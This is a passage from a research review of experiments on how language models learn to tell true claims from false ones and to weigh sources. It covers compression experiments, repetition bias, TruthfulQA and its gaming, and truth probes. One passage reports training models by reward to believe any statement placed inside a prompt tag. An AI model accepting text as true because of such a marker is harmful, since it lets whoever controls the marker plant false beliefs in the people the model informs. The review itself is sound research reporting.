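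The main task uses four-token sequences, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, made of two subjects ($x$ and $x'$), each followed by an attribute ($y$ and $y'$), such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Every subject has one correct attribute. For each sequence, a hidden bit $T$ equals 1 with probability $\rho$, in which case both attributes are correct. Otherwise the generator draws both at random. After reading $x$, $y$ and $x'$, a model that has memorised the correct attributes can predict $y'$ better if it has inferred $T$ from the first pair.

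The size of the benefit follows from the losses. Let there be $m$ possible attributes, with $m$ large. A model that ignores $T$ should give the correct attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and every other attribute $(1-\rho)/m$. A model that knows $T$ is certain of the correct attribute when $T=1$ and spreads its probability evenly when $T=0$. The difference between their average losses is

$$\Big[-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2\frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big]-(1-\rho)\log_2 m=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

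The right-hand side is the binary entropy of $\rho$. It is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are. Training on next-token prediction alone therefore rewards a model for representing $T$, but only slightly when falsehoods are rare.

With $\rho=0.99$, a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learned the task in two phases. Within about 1,000 training batches it had memorised the attributes, and it predicted the correct one with near certainty even when the first pair was false. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, a linear probe could suddenly separate true sequences from false ones. At about the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute a lower probability after a false first pair. Raising $\rho$ to 0.999 delayed the second phase, and with no false sequences it never happened.

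The network detects falsehood by comparing the attribute in the text with the one it has memorised. In a simplified version that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed mathematically, the contributions of the subject and the attribute partly cancel when the two match, which leaves a shorter vector. The next operation rescales every vector to the same length, so it magnifies what remains of a shorter one, including the prediction for the second subject. The next prediction is therefore sharper after a match than after a mismatch.

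In this task, "true" means the attribute that most often follows a subject in training, as Ravfogel and colleagues state. If 99% of the sequences had paired the Great Wall with "visible from the Moon", the network would have grouped that pairing with the truths and an accurate one with the falsehoods. The experiment shows how a model can learn to separate statements that agree with most of its training text from those that don't, but it can't show that a model separates truth from popular error, because the task contains no popular errors.

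The hypothesis also holds only if falsehoods cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled mentions of events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the mentions were labelled certainly false. If false mentions were scattered independently, two mentions from the same article would both be false with probability $0.0209^2\approx0.00044$. The observed probability was 0.0009, about twice as high.

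The association is real but weak. If one mention in an article is false, the chance that another is false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%. In the four-token task, by comparison, one false attribute makes it certain that the other is random too. Knowing one label would save about 0.0003 bits when predicting another, compared with 0.15 bits if the two always agreed. The labels are also only a proxy for false statements. They record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place contains a "certainly false" event. Clustering may be much stronger on conspiracy websites than in the news, but these figures don't measure that.

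Large models respond to false sentences earlier in a text. When Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama-3-8B, an openly available model, complete sentences about which language a person speaks, it assigned the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Its activations also separated true sentences from false ones. But in both models, recognising a falsehood made the true answer less likely.

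### Scattered errors and consistent ones

The compression hypothesis applies even when the surrounding text has no clues about which answer is correct. Training a model to predict text is equivalent to training it to compress text, because a continuation to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode. A correct rule of arithmetic covers every problem, while errors that follow no rule must be memorised one by one. A model with limited capacity or training might therefore learn the rule better than the errors. By the same reasoning, a false rule that everyone applied consistently should be about as easy to learn as the true one.

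In the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested these predictions by training transformers from scratch on mathematical derivations. The main corpora each contained 5,000 problems, and every problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. For example, $3(2x+5)-4x$ simplifies to $2x+15$. Under random errors, the incorrect solution might contain a mistake in the last step and end with $2x+11$. Under coherent errors, the incorrect solutions to all problems of the same type would follow a single false rule, such as $a(b+c)=ab+c$, which gives $2x+5$ here.

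Researchers usually measure a model's preference by pair accuracy, the proportion of problems on which it finds the correct solution more likely than one incorrect solution. This is misleading when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a model gives half of its probability to the correct answer and spreads the other half over 12 possible errors. It has only matched the frequencies in its training text, yet the correct answer beats any particular error by 12 to 1. Krestnikov instead listed every incorrect solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem and calculated

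$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that matches frequencies has a share of 50%, however many possible errors there are. The table shows results for models of four sizes, measured in parameters (the values that training adjusts).

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
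| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 9 points above the frequency-matching value when the errors were random. Pair accuracy was 87.4%, more than 37 points above 50%, so it overstated the effect about fourfold. At the same model size, the share was 59.4% with a separate corpus in which each problem had either a correct or an incorrect solution.

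The smaller models had low shares because they had not learned the mathematics well enough to avoid assigning probability to solutions that never appeared in training, so this doesn't show that they preferred errors. With a related corpus that contained no errors, the share should have been 100%, but the smallest model scored 64.1% and the largest 99.7%.

Nine points is a modest effect, and a perfect predictor of this corpus would show none, because matching the frequencies minimises the loss. The preference must therefore come from what is easy for a network to learn, not from the training objective. The measure also ignores wrong answers that are not on the list, so a model that put some of its probability on those would get a higher share without favouring the truth. Krestnikov acknowledges that the error-free corpus doesn't rule out a bias in models trained on contradictions.

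Models showed no preference for the correct solution over coherent errors at any size. The correct solution's share was slightly under 50% because the false solutions were shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. When both solutions had the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. For models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was also within about one percentage point of 50%.

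Krestnikov found the same on ordinary text. He took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on an even mixture of original and altered paragraphs, models preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each paragraph has only one false version. In the thought experiment about rainbow-coloured apples, the model could draw on other training data that described ordinary apples. Consistent replacement removes that help because the altered paragraphs are consistent with one another about where Tokyo is.

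One coherent false rule did lose to the correct solution. It changed the result of the first multiplication in a derivation in the same way every time and left the later steps correct. The correct solution had a share of 55.6% against this rule at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. The rule may have lost because it conflicts with correct multiplications elsewhere in the corpus, but Krestnikov has no measurements that explain the result. So consistency doesn't always protect a falsehood, and nobody can yet tell from these results when it does.

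### The compression claim that failed

An earlier version of the preprint claimed that models prefer the truth more strongly when the false alternative takes more information to describe. The main evidence came from corpora that mixed several false rules at random. Adding a second false rule raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, which looked like a large penalty for complexity. But when Krestnikov measured the correct answer's share of the probability on the same models, it was 47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two. The second rule had only split the probability of a false answer between two answers.

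Krestnikov then tested a single false rule that added a number from a table, varying the table from 1 entry to 64. As the table grew, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against only the error that appeared in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against all the errors the table could have produced. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over many wrong answers, so comparing the correct answer with only one of them overstates the model's preference for the correct answer. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression as an interpretation that his experiments don't measure.

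A further experiment fits better with predictability. It kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed and varied the rule for choosing among them. In the easiest version, which a model can learn, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten offsets to add to the correct product. Harder versions used the sum of two or three last digits. Another version used every number in the problem, and no model learned that rule. The table gives the shares for models with 474 million parameters.

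| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From all the numbers in the problem | 54.8% |
| From three last digits | 48.8% |
| From two last digits | 49.2% |
| From one last digit | 43.4% |

The correct answer did best when the model couldn't predict which error would appear. Where the correct answer had only 43.4% of the probability, it still had about 65% when compared only with the error that the rule selected, so the result doesn't show a preference for a learnable falsehood. More than half of the false probability was on other wrong answers. The low share could mean that the models had shifted towards the false system, or just that they were less sure of the right answer. Krestnikov says he can't tell which from his saved results. The corpora also contained different problems, which might have differed in difficulty.

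### Learning which text to trust

A model could also improve its predictions by learning which sources usually agree with the rest of the text, much as data-fusion algorithms do. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) showed that ordinary training can produce a weak version of this behaviour.

The method replaces the names of famous people with made-up ones. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", xyz stands for Cleopatra, and "qwerty" is a random tag that represents a source. Other training examples are questions and answers that use the made-up names. If the definition has one tag, the answers always fit the person it names (for example, "queen" when the question is what xyz did), and if it has another tag, they never do.

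Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on these examples, then on definitions of new names, with no questions or answers. The model then answered questions about the new names better when their definitions carried the reliable tag. It predicted the text of both sets of definitions equally well, so the tag affected how much it used their content elsewhere. The effect was small, and it was clearer in larger models.

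The researchers tested whether the model looks up the tag when it answers a question. A linear probe couldn't recover the tag from the activations at that point, so this is unlikely. They think it more likely that the first stage of training leaves the model in a state where learning a definition with the reliable tag also changes its answers to related questions. They found some support by comparing the directions of the training updates, but the evidence is incomplete.

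One result doesn't fit neatly with learned trust. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues introduced a third tag that the model had never seen, the model was better at identifying the people behind the new names than it was with the reliable tag. The model may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable source, but that wouldn't explain why it did better with an unknown source than with a good one, and the researchers couldn't explain this either. When they trained on everything in a single stage, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

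Real text has no such tags, but it varies in style and spelling. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies of each, which differed in style or spelling. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on equal numbers of examples of each version. The model favoured facts from newspaper-style text over those from novel-style text 63.9% of the time, and facts from correctly spelled text over those from misspelled text 59.5% of the time. The preference for newspaper style was much stronger for birth dates (80.1%) than for employers (55.0%). It persisted when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model wasn't just matching their style.

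Since all the people were fictional, neither biography was true. Li and colleagues suggest that a model favours styles whose claims usually agree with the rest of its training data, and they tested this with invented newspapers. For some people, nine neutral biographies supported one newspaper's version and one supported the other's. For the test people, the only evidence was a single biography from each newspaper. The model came to prefer the newspaper that had agreed with the majority elsewhere. It learned this even when the sources differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

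The original preference for newspaper style was just as easy to change. It disappeared when newspaper and novel versions had equal support, and reversed when 90% of the support favoured the novel versions. The preference could plausibly have come from agreement with the majority, though Li and colleagues did not test this in pre-training, where the preference first arose. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that models also favour institutional sources when the conflicting claims are in the prompt.

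Developers can train a response to a marker much more directly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach models from three families to believe statements placed inside a tag in the prompt. When tested on 50 statements from public datasets that were not part of the training, the models believed between 74% and 100% of them without citing the prompt as their source. Belief in statements from outside the training data rose with the number of training examples, from about 16% after 100 examples to about 60% after 4,000. A model can evidently learn to accept marked text as true even when the marker is unrelated to accuracy.

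### What training filters out and what it leaves

The difference between scattered and consistent errors is sharper when errors outnumber the truth. Krestnikov trained models with 86 million parameters on corpora that gave each problem one correct solution and four random errors. If the models had simply matched these frequencies, the correct solution's share would have been 20%. Its actual share was 36%, or 31% on problems whose solutions all had the same length. A true answer can thus keep much of its probability even when most of the text on a question is wrong, provided the errors disagree with one another.

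When the errors in the training text agree with each other, models prefer whichever answer is more common. When coherent errors made up 60% of the corpus, the smallest models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when they made up 80%, the figure rose to 90%. Most popular misconceptions are coherent in this way, because people who believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon all give the same answer. Nothing in these results suggests that a model would filter out such a claim merely because it is false.

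Learned trust in reliable sources could help a model when careful writers reject an error. If textbooks have proved reliable on a thousand other questions, the model may give extra weight to a textbook that denies the error. Krasheninnikov and colleagues report a similar effect. When a tag had been right for 95% of names, the model was more likely to adopt a definition with that tag, even if it contradicted the questions and answers, than a definition from the unreliable source that agreed with them. But a model estimates a source's reliability from its agreement with other training text. If most reputable writers shared a mistake, the model would give less weight to a lone dissenter, as a data-fusion algorithm would. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead models in this way because support for them can seem consistent.

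The remaining possibility is that a consistent falsehood conflicts with something else in the training text. Krestnikov tried adding steps that used one kind of mathematical task to check the result of another, so that a false rule would have consequences outside its own area. Pair accuracy rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest models and from 51% to 61% at 86 million parameters. This is the preprint's most encouraging evidence that models can use conflicts to detect errors, but it is also one of the least secure results, because Krestnikov did not calculate the share for these models. The gain could therefore come from the same bias in pair accuracy that produced his withdrawn claim.

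## Tests of how models weigh sources, repetition and popular errors

A model that predicts its training text well should repeat a popular error, because the text usually contains that error. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called false answers that a model gives because people often write them "imitative falsehoods". They contrasted these with failures to learn, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1,241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). As models grow and fit their training text more closely, they should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods.

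### TruthfulQA and its limits

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, in 38 categories that include health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. "No comment" counted as truthful, so the 58% overstates how often the model answered correctly. 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

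The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Lin and colleagues had discarded many questions that GPT-3 reliably got right, so the remaining questions might have had odd wording that confused large models. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these questions. Truthfulness also declined with size in a model family that was not used to choose the original questions. Most of the decline therefore came from the misconceptions rather than the phrasing.

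That decline has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that the strongest one tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. Post-training explains part of the change, since models with only pre-training score well below assistants of similar general ability. But pre-trained models also seem to improve with size now, which is harder to explain. Larger models may be better at learning which writers are reliable, or they may just have learned more corrections.

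A high score on TruthfulQA is no longer strong evidence that a model is truthful. In the original multiple-choice version, several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one true answer and one false one. Six surface features, such as whether an answer opens with a negation, still help to tell the two apart, according to *judging by the cover*. Models may not exploit such cues much, because they score similarly on both versions. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date. The questions have also been public for years. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026)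 cites evidence that they have contaminated training data, and *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) describes this as inevitable for any public benchmark.

Fixing all of this would still leave a bigger problem, which is that a model could get a perfect score by recalling published corrections. Lin and colleagues gave each question a source that supports its true answers, often an easily found page such as a Wikipedia article, so every misconception in the benchmark had already been corrected somewhere. To see how models weigh conflicting claims, researchers need claims that no model has read about before.

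### Which sources models prefer

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 openly available models on 7,440 conflicts about invented people, buildings and organisations. Each conflict consisted of two small tables that gave different values for one fact, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between answers A and B. The sources were also invented, and included government agencies and newspapers in fictional towns, social media users with random names, and ordinary people.

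They measured how much the sources changed the model's answer:

$$SP=P(A\mid\text{sources shown})-P(A\mid\text{no sources shown})$$

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If this rises to 70% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the source preference is 15 percentage points in favour of the agency. Subtracting the original 55% removes any preference for the answer itself. Schuster and colleagues averaged this difference over all the conflicts, showing each one in both orders because models also favour answers based on their position.

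All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source to one without. Overall, the models ranked governments first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A source's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

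The most careful response to two unfamiliar sources is often that the question can't be settled. When Schuster and colleagues added that option, most models seldom chose it. When asked directly which source was more credible, models usually showed the same preference as in their behaviour, but more strongly. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, a significant preference reversed. A model's answer about a source's credibility is therefore an unreliable guide to how it will use that source.

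### Repetition and agreement

Models tend to side with the majority of the documents they are given. They could be responding to how many sources agree or just to how many times the text appears. To find out which, Schuster and colleagues tested a government agency against social media users in three ways. They measured how far the models' preference moved from a baseline in which each side had one table.

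| What supported the users' answer | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

A shift towards the majority can be justified. If all three sources are independent, two users who are each right 70% of the time (combined odds of about 5.4 to 1) outweigh an agency that is right 80% of the time (4 to 1). If each user is right only 60% of the time, the agency outweighs them.

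The shift was more than five times larger when two users posted a table each than when both were named above one table, although the evidence is the same. A second copy from the same user adds no evidence either, but it produced nearly 90% of the shift that two different users did. Most of the apparent deference to the majority is therefore repetition bias, the tendency to favour a claim because it appears more than once. With two tables on the users' side, whether from one user or two, all the models ended up preferring the social media answer to the government's.

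People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hearing a claim even once makes it seem more accurate the next time they hear it. For models, the obvious danger is propaganda that floods the web with copies of the same story.

Schuster and colleagues instructed models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option, and told them that simple repetition should not influence the choice. This weakened the bias, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

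Further training worked better. They took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, and trained a copy of it (the student) to imitate the original (the teacher). The student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=0.2\,D(\text{teacher on }U,\ \text{student on }U)+0.8\,D(\text{teacher on }U,\ \text{student on }R)$$

where $U$ is a prompt without repetition, $R$ is the same prompt with one table repeated, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's source preferences close to the teacher's. The second trains the student to answer a prompt with repetition as the teacher would have answered it without.

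The researchers trained the model with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media users. The training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2. Before training, the model preferred government agencies to social media users by only 3.4 points, so it took little repetition to overturn that preference.

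The improvement is real but narrow, because the student has learned to ignore a duplicate table, which is easier than working out whether two differently worded articles share an origin. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the remedy extends to more realistic settings. The main experiments also measured the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, so the models couldn't reason before answering.

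### Unreliable text and models that reason

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested models on text from web pages, which has a style that tables lack. They collected real paragraphs on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They showed a model one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", in both orders, and calculated each paragraph's win rate, the share of pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

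The paragraphs that won tended to be the ones most relevant to the question. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised a paragraph's win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone had no effect or lowered the win rate slightly. Relevance does not indicate accuracy, so choosing by relevance is a poor way to settle a dispute. However, a language model wrote the added references, so ignoring them was not obviously a mistake. Wan and colleagues also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models had little information for judging the sources. The models date from 2023 and answered without reasoning first.

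In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) included web addresses and tested models that reason before answering. They generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous rants. In one pair, an encyclopaedia entry gives an agency's annual budget as \$11 billion, while a character in a story recalls reading that it was \$9.5 billion. The researchers prompted the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

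Depending on the task, models had to decline to answer when the only relevant document was unreliable, choose between a reliable document and an unreliable one, or write a summary that used nothing from the unreliable one. The table gives error rates, with the range across source pairs or source types.

| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | 99–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
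| Choose between documents | 10–34% | 1–28% | 3–29% |
| Write a clean summary | 20–79% | 41–87% | 5–67% |

Of these three, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before they answer, and it helped when they had to choose. Apart from one pair of sources, o3 never made more than 8% errors on that task. It helped o3 not at all when it should have declined to answer, and in summaries o3 had a higher error rate than GPT-4o with every pair of sources except Wikipedia and Reddit. (The highest error rates in summaries came from Reddit, which Ahdritz and Kleiman class as potentially trustworthy, so borrowing from it is less serious than borrowing from fan fiction.)

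All the models could identify the better sources when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked them separately, but they didn't consistently act on this. In its reasoning in one case, Gemini described fan fiction as "not a factual source", but its summary included a Climate Resilience Grant Program that appeared only in the story. In another test, with real news articles, Gemini rated the Reuters article as more trustworthy than the competing one but still answered "I don't know".

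A model can also judge a claim by its content. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated the same quantity. One source sometimes supported its figure with impossible statistics. For example, an analyst put customer retention at 49%, from a sample of 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. The standard formula gives a much wider interval:

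$$49\%\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.49\times0.51}{2400}}\approx49\%\pm2\ \text{points}$$

The reported interval is therefore more than 60 times too narrow. To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley calculated

$$\text{SPI}=\frac{\text{model's estimate}-\text{average of the others}}{\text{analyst's figure}-\text{average of the others}}$$

which is 0 if the model sides with the other sources and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. In one run the others' consensus was about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked in its reasoning that the interval was suspiciously tight, then decided to give the analyst significant weight and settled on an estimate of 52% to 55%. That is an SPI of between 0.82 and 0.91.

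This was typical. When models reviewed the retention claim by itself, they identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the conversation, five models whose reasoning Pradhan and Goley could read questioned it only 12% to 29% of the time, and they endorsed the analyst anyway about half the time or more. Across all three subject areas, adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of methods gave a source about 74% as much extra influence as adding valid statistics did. When asked which source was most credible, models picked the one with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time.

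When reviewing claims in isolation, the models could name the right flaw, but all six also criticised the valid claims because the prompt had led them to look for faults. The two other subjects needed more specialist knowledge, and on one of them no model identified the flaw more than 23% of the time.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that instructions to check the numbers produce blanket scepticism, but their figures look a little more hopeful. A checklist of specific statistical tests lowered the SPI of a source with impossible statistics by 0.39 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.22 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.18 and 0.04 for a source with valid statistics. Both models trusted both sources less, but the drop was considerably larger for the impossible statistics. However, the checklist named the exact flaws to look for, which can't be done for an error nobody has noticed.

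### Does confidence move with the evidence?

Bayes' rule gives these tests a common standard. A report that supports a claim should raise the model's confidence in the claim, and an irrelevant report should leave that confidence unchanged. The order of the reports should make no difference, and neither should a second copy of the same report.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) examined whether models' confidence follows rules of this kind. Models passed the easiest test, in that evidence that helped to establish the correct answer increased their confidence in it for every model, dataset and method of measuring confidence. Evidence that pointed to a different answer led to low confidence, which the paper interprets as a sign that models weren't simply adopting that answer. But a model that copied whatever it had just read would also become more confident after reading the right answer. The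 repetition experiments also show that the amount by which models' confidence changes can be badly wrong.

A harder test comes from Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, who studied 13 models, several of them released in 2026. Two sources disagree about something, for example who is in charge of a task, and the prompt describes how often each source's past reports turned out to be right. Zhang and colleagues then exchange the two track records and leave everything else as it was. If one source supports answer A and the other supports B, the effect of the exchange is

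$$\Delta=P(\text{choose }B\mid B\text{'s source has the better record})-P(\text{choose }B\mid A\text{'s source has the better record})$$

When sources differ only in their track records, a model has the best chance of being right if it always sides with the source with the better record, and a model that does so scores 100 points. Similar comparisons test whether a model's answers are affected by reports coming from independent observations, and by which report appears first. The order of the reports should have no effect.

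| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of exchanging records | Effect of independence | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Every model in the table could identify which source had the better record. Qwen3.8-27B did not use this information when choosing an answer, while GPT-6 Sol used it fully. Text order had little effect on most of these models, but it shifted the choices of two others by about 40 points. When the prompt included a trusted record that settled the question, all six were right at least 96% of the time. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the differences between the models.

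The independence column matters most for popular errors, because people mostly spread them by copying. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded strongly to whether reports had separate origins, whereas GPT-6 Sol barely responded. But the experiment varied track record, quality of evidence and independence together, so independence would have no effect on a model that always followed the better track record. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol counts copies as separate evidence when track records are equal.

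At least some larger models can follow a good rule for weighing sources when someone states it, even if they don't apply it by default. Zhang and colleagues gave some Qwen models the same evidence rearranged into structured records, then added an explicit principle for weighting it. In two models with 27 billion parameters, adding the principle raised the effect of track records by 39 and 47 points compared with the structured records alone. A 9-billion-parameter model showed no comparable gain.

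All of these experiments put the documents in the prompt. An assistant that searches the web also decides what to look for, which results to open and when to stop, and any of those choices could keep it from reading a dissenting source.

### Is weighing sources a form of truth-seeking?

Whether a model's weighting of sources is truth-seeking depends on what the weights respond to. A fixed preference for official sources will often give the right answer, but it isn't truth-seeking. In the example of LatGPT, an imaginary model from 1543, the official source was the Pope, and a model with the preferences that Schuster and colleagues found would probably have sided with him. They decline to recommend any ranking of sources, partly because lobbyists can capture institutions and partly because a marginalised individual is sometimes the more credible witness. A preference for large newspapers and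 popular accounts is even further from truth-seeking, because it also favours popular errors.

Track records and independence are better grounds for trusting a source, because they bear on whether it is likely to be right this time. A model that changes sides when the records change does part of what LatGPT did when it ranked observations above the Pope. GPT-6 Sol's result is the clearest example so far, but the prompt told it how each source's past reports had compared with trusted checks. Outside the laboratory, a model would have to estimate those records itself and would face the same circularity as data-fusion algorithms.

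Under the definition introduced with LatGPT, truth-seeking means that a model challenges its own beliefs. Most of these tests use invented facts so that the model has no existing beliefs about them. They are good tests of a skill that truth-seeking requires, but a model could have that skill and never apply it to its own beliefs.

Even a model that weighs sources perfectly can only choose among the answers they offer, so weighing them can't expose an error they all share. But a model can reject the impossible confidence interval by using the sample size and the standard formula, no matter who reported it or how many others agree. The models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment mostly didn't look for that flaw during the conversation, though they could usually find it when they did.

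## Probing studies: is truth represented inside the model?

A model that can pick out the better source when asked, but relies on the worse one anyway, has information that its answers don't show but its activations might. Researchers have trained many linear probes for truth, and these work well on simple facts. Researchers disagree about what the probes detect, because nearly all the sentences in these experiments are either true and widely believed or false and widely rejected.

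### How to fit a truth probe

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence that truth probes work. Marks and Tegmark began with statements about facts that a model had very likely learned, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false). Each set of statements covered one topic in one sentence pattern, so little besides truth varied within a set. They also sampled countries for the false statements at the same rates as they appeared in the true ones. Otherwise, a probe could have learned that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

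A model computes activations for every token at every layer, so the next step was to find out which ones matter. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2, an openly available model, two labelled examples and asked it to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE. They then copied in activations from a second run in which the city was Toronto, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. Three groups of activations made a difference. The first was at the city's name, the second was at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer, and the third was at the end of the statement, including its full stop, where the model seems to store a summary of the sentence. Their probes read the third group.

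Each statement is now a list of numbers $x$ with a label. A probe based on logistic regression computes

$$p(x)=\sigma(\theta\cdot x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\theta$ holds one weight for each activation. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights that make the correct labels as probable as possible, and the resulting $\theta$ is the truth direction. A good fit to the training statements proves little. The largest LLaMA-2 model has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, and with, say, 1,500 statements, some $\theta$ will fit almost any labelling, even a random one. Researchers therefore test the probe on new statements, preferably about a different topic.

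A simpler method subtracts the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones:

$$\theta_{\text{mm}}=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$$

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give quite different directions. Suppose each statement had only two activations. True statements average 2 higher than false ones on the first and the same on the second. Another feature, such as how famous the city is, raises or lowers both activations by the same amount (with a variance of 1), and each activation also has a little independent noise (with a variance of 0.1). The best linear classifier gives the second activation nearly as much weight as the first, with the opposite sign, so that the city's fame cancels out. If the variation is normally distributed, this classifier is right 99% of the time, compared with 83% for the difference of means. But its direction is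 42 degrees away from the direction in which true and false statements differ on average. Logistic regression is therefore better for classifying statements like those in the training set, but the difference of means may be better for finding the direction the model uses.

### A method that needs no labels

People who label statements pass their own mistakes on to the probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by relying only on logic. If a statement is true, its negation is false, so a truth probe should give the two versions, $x^+$ and $x^-$, probabilities that add up to one. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that minimises the average over many pairs of

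$$\mathcal{L}=\big[p(x^+)+p(x^-)-1\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities sum to one. The second penalises a probe that assigns 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and the contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.8 gives 1.13. Before fitting, the method subtracts the affirmative versions' average activations from each affirmative version, and does the same for the negations, so that the probe can't simply separate the affirmative versions from the negations. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because 0.1 and 0.9 give the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1.

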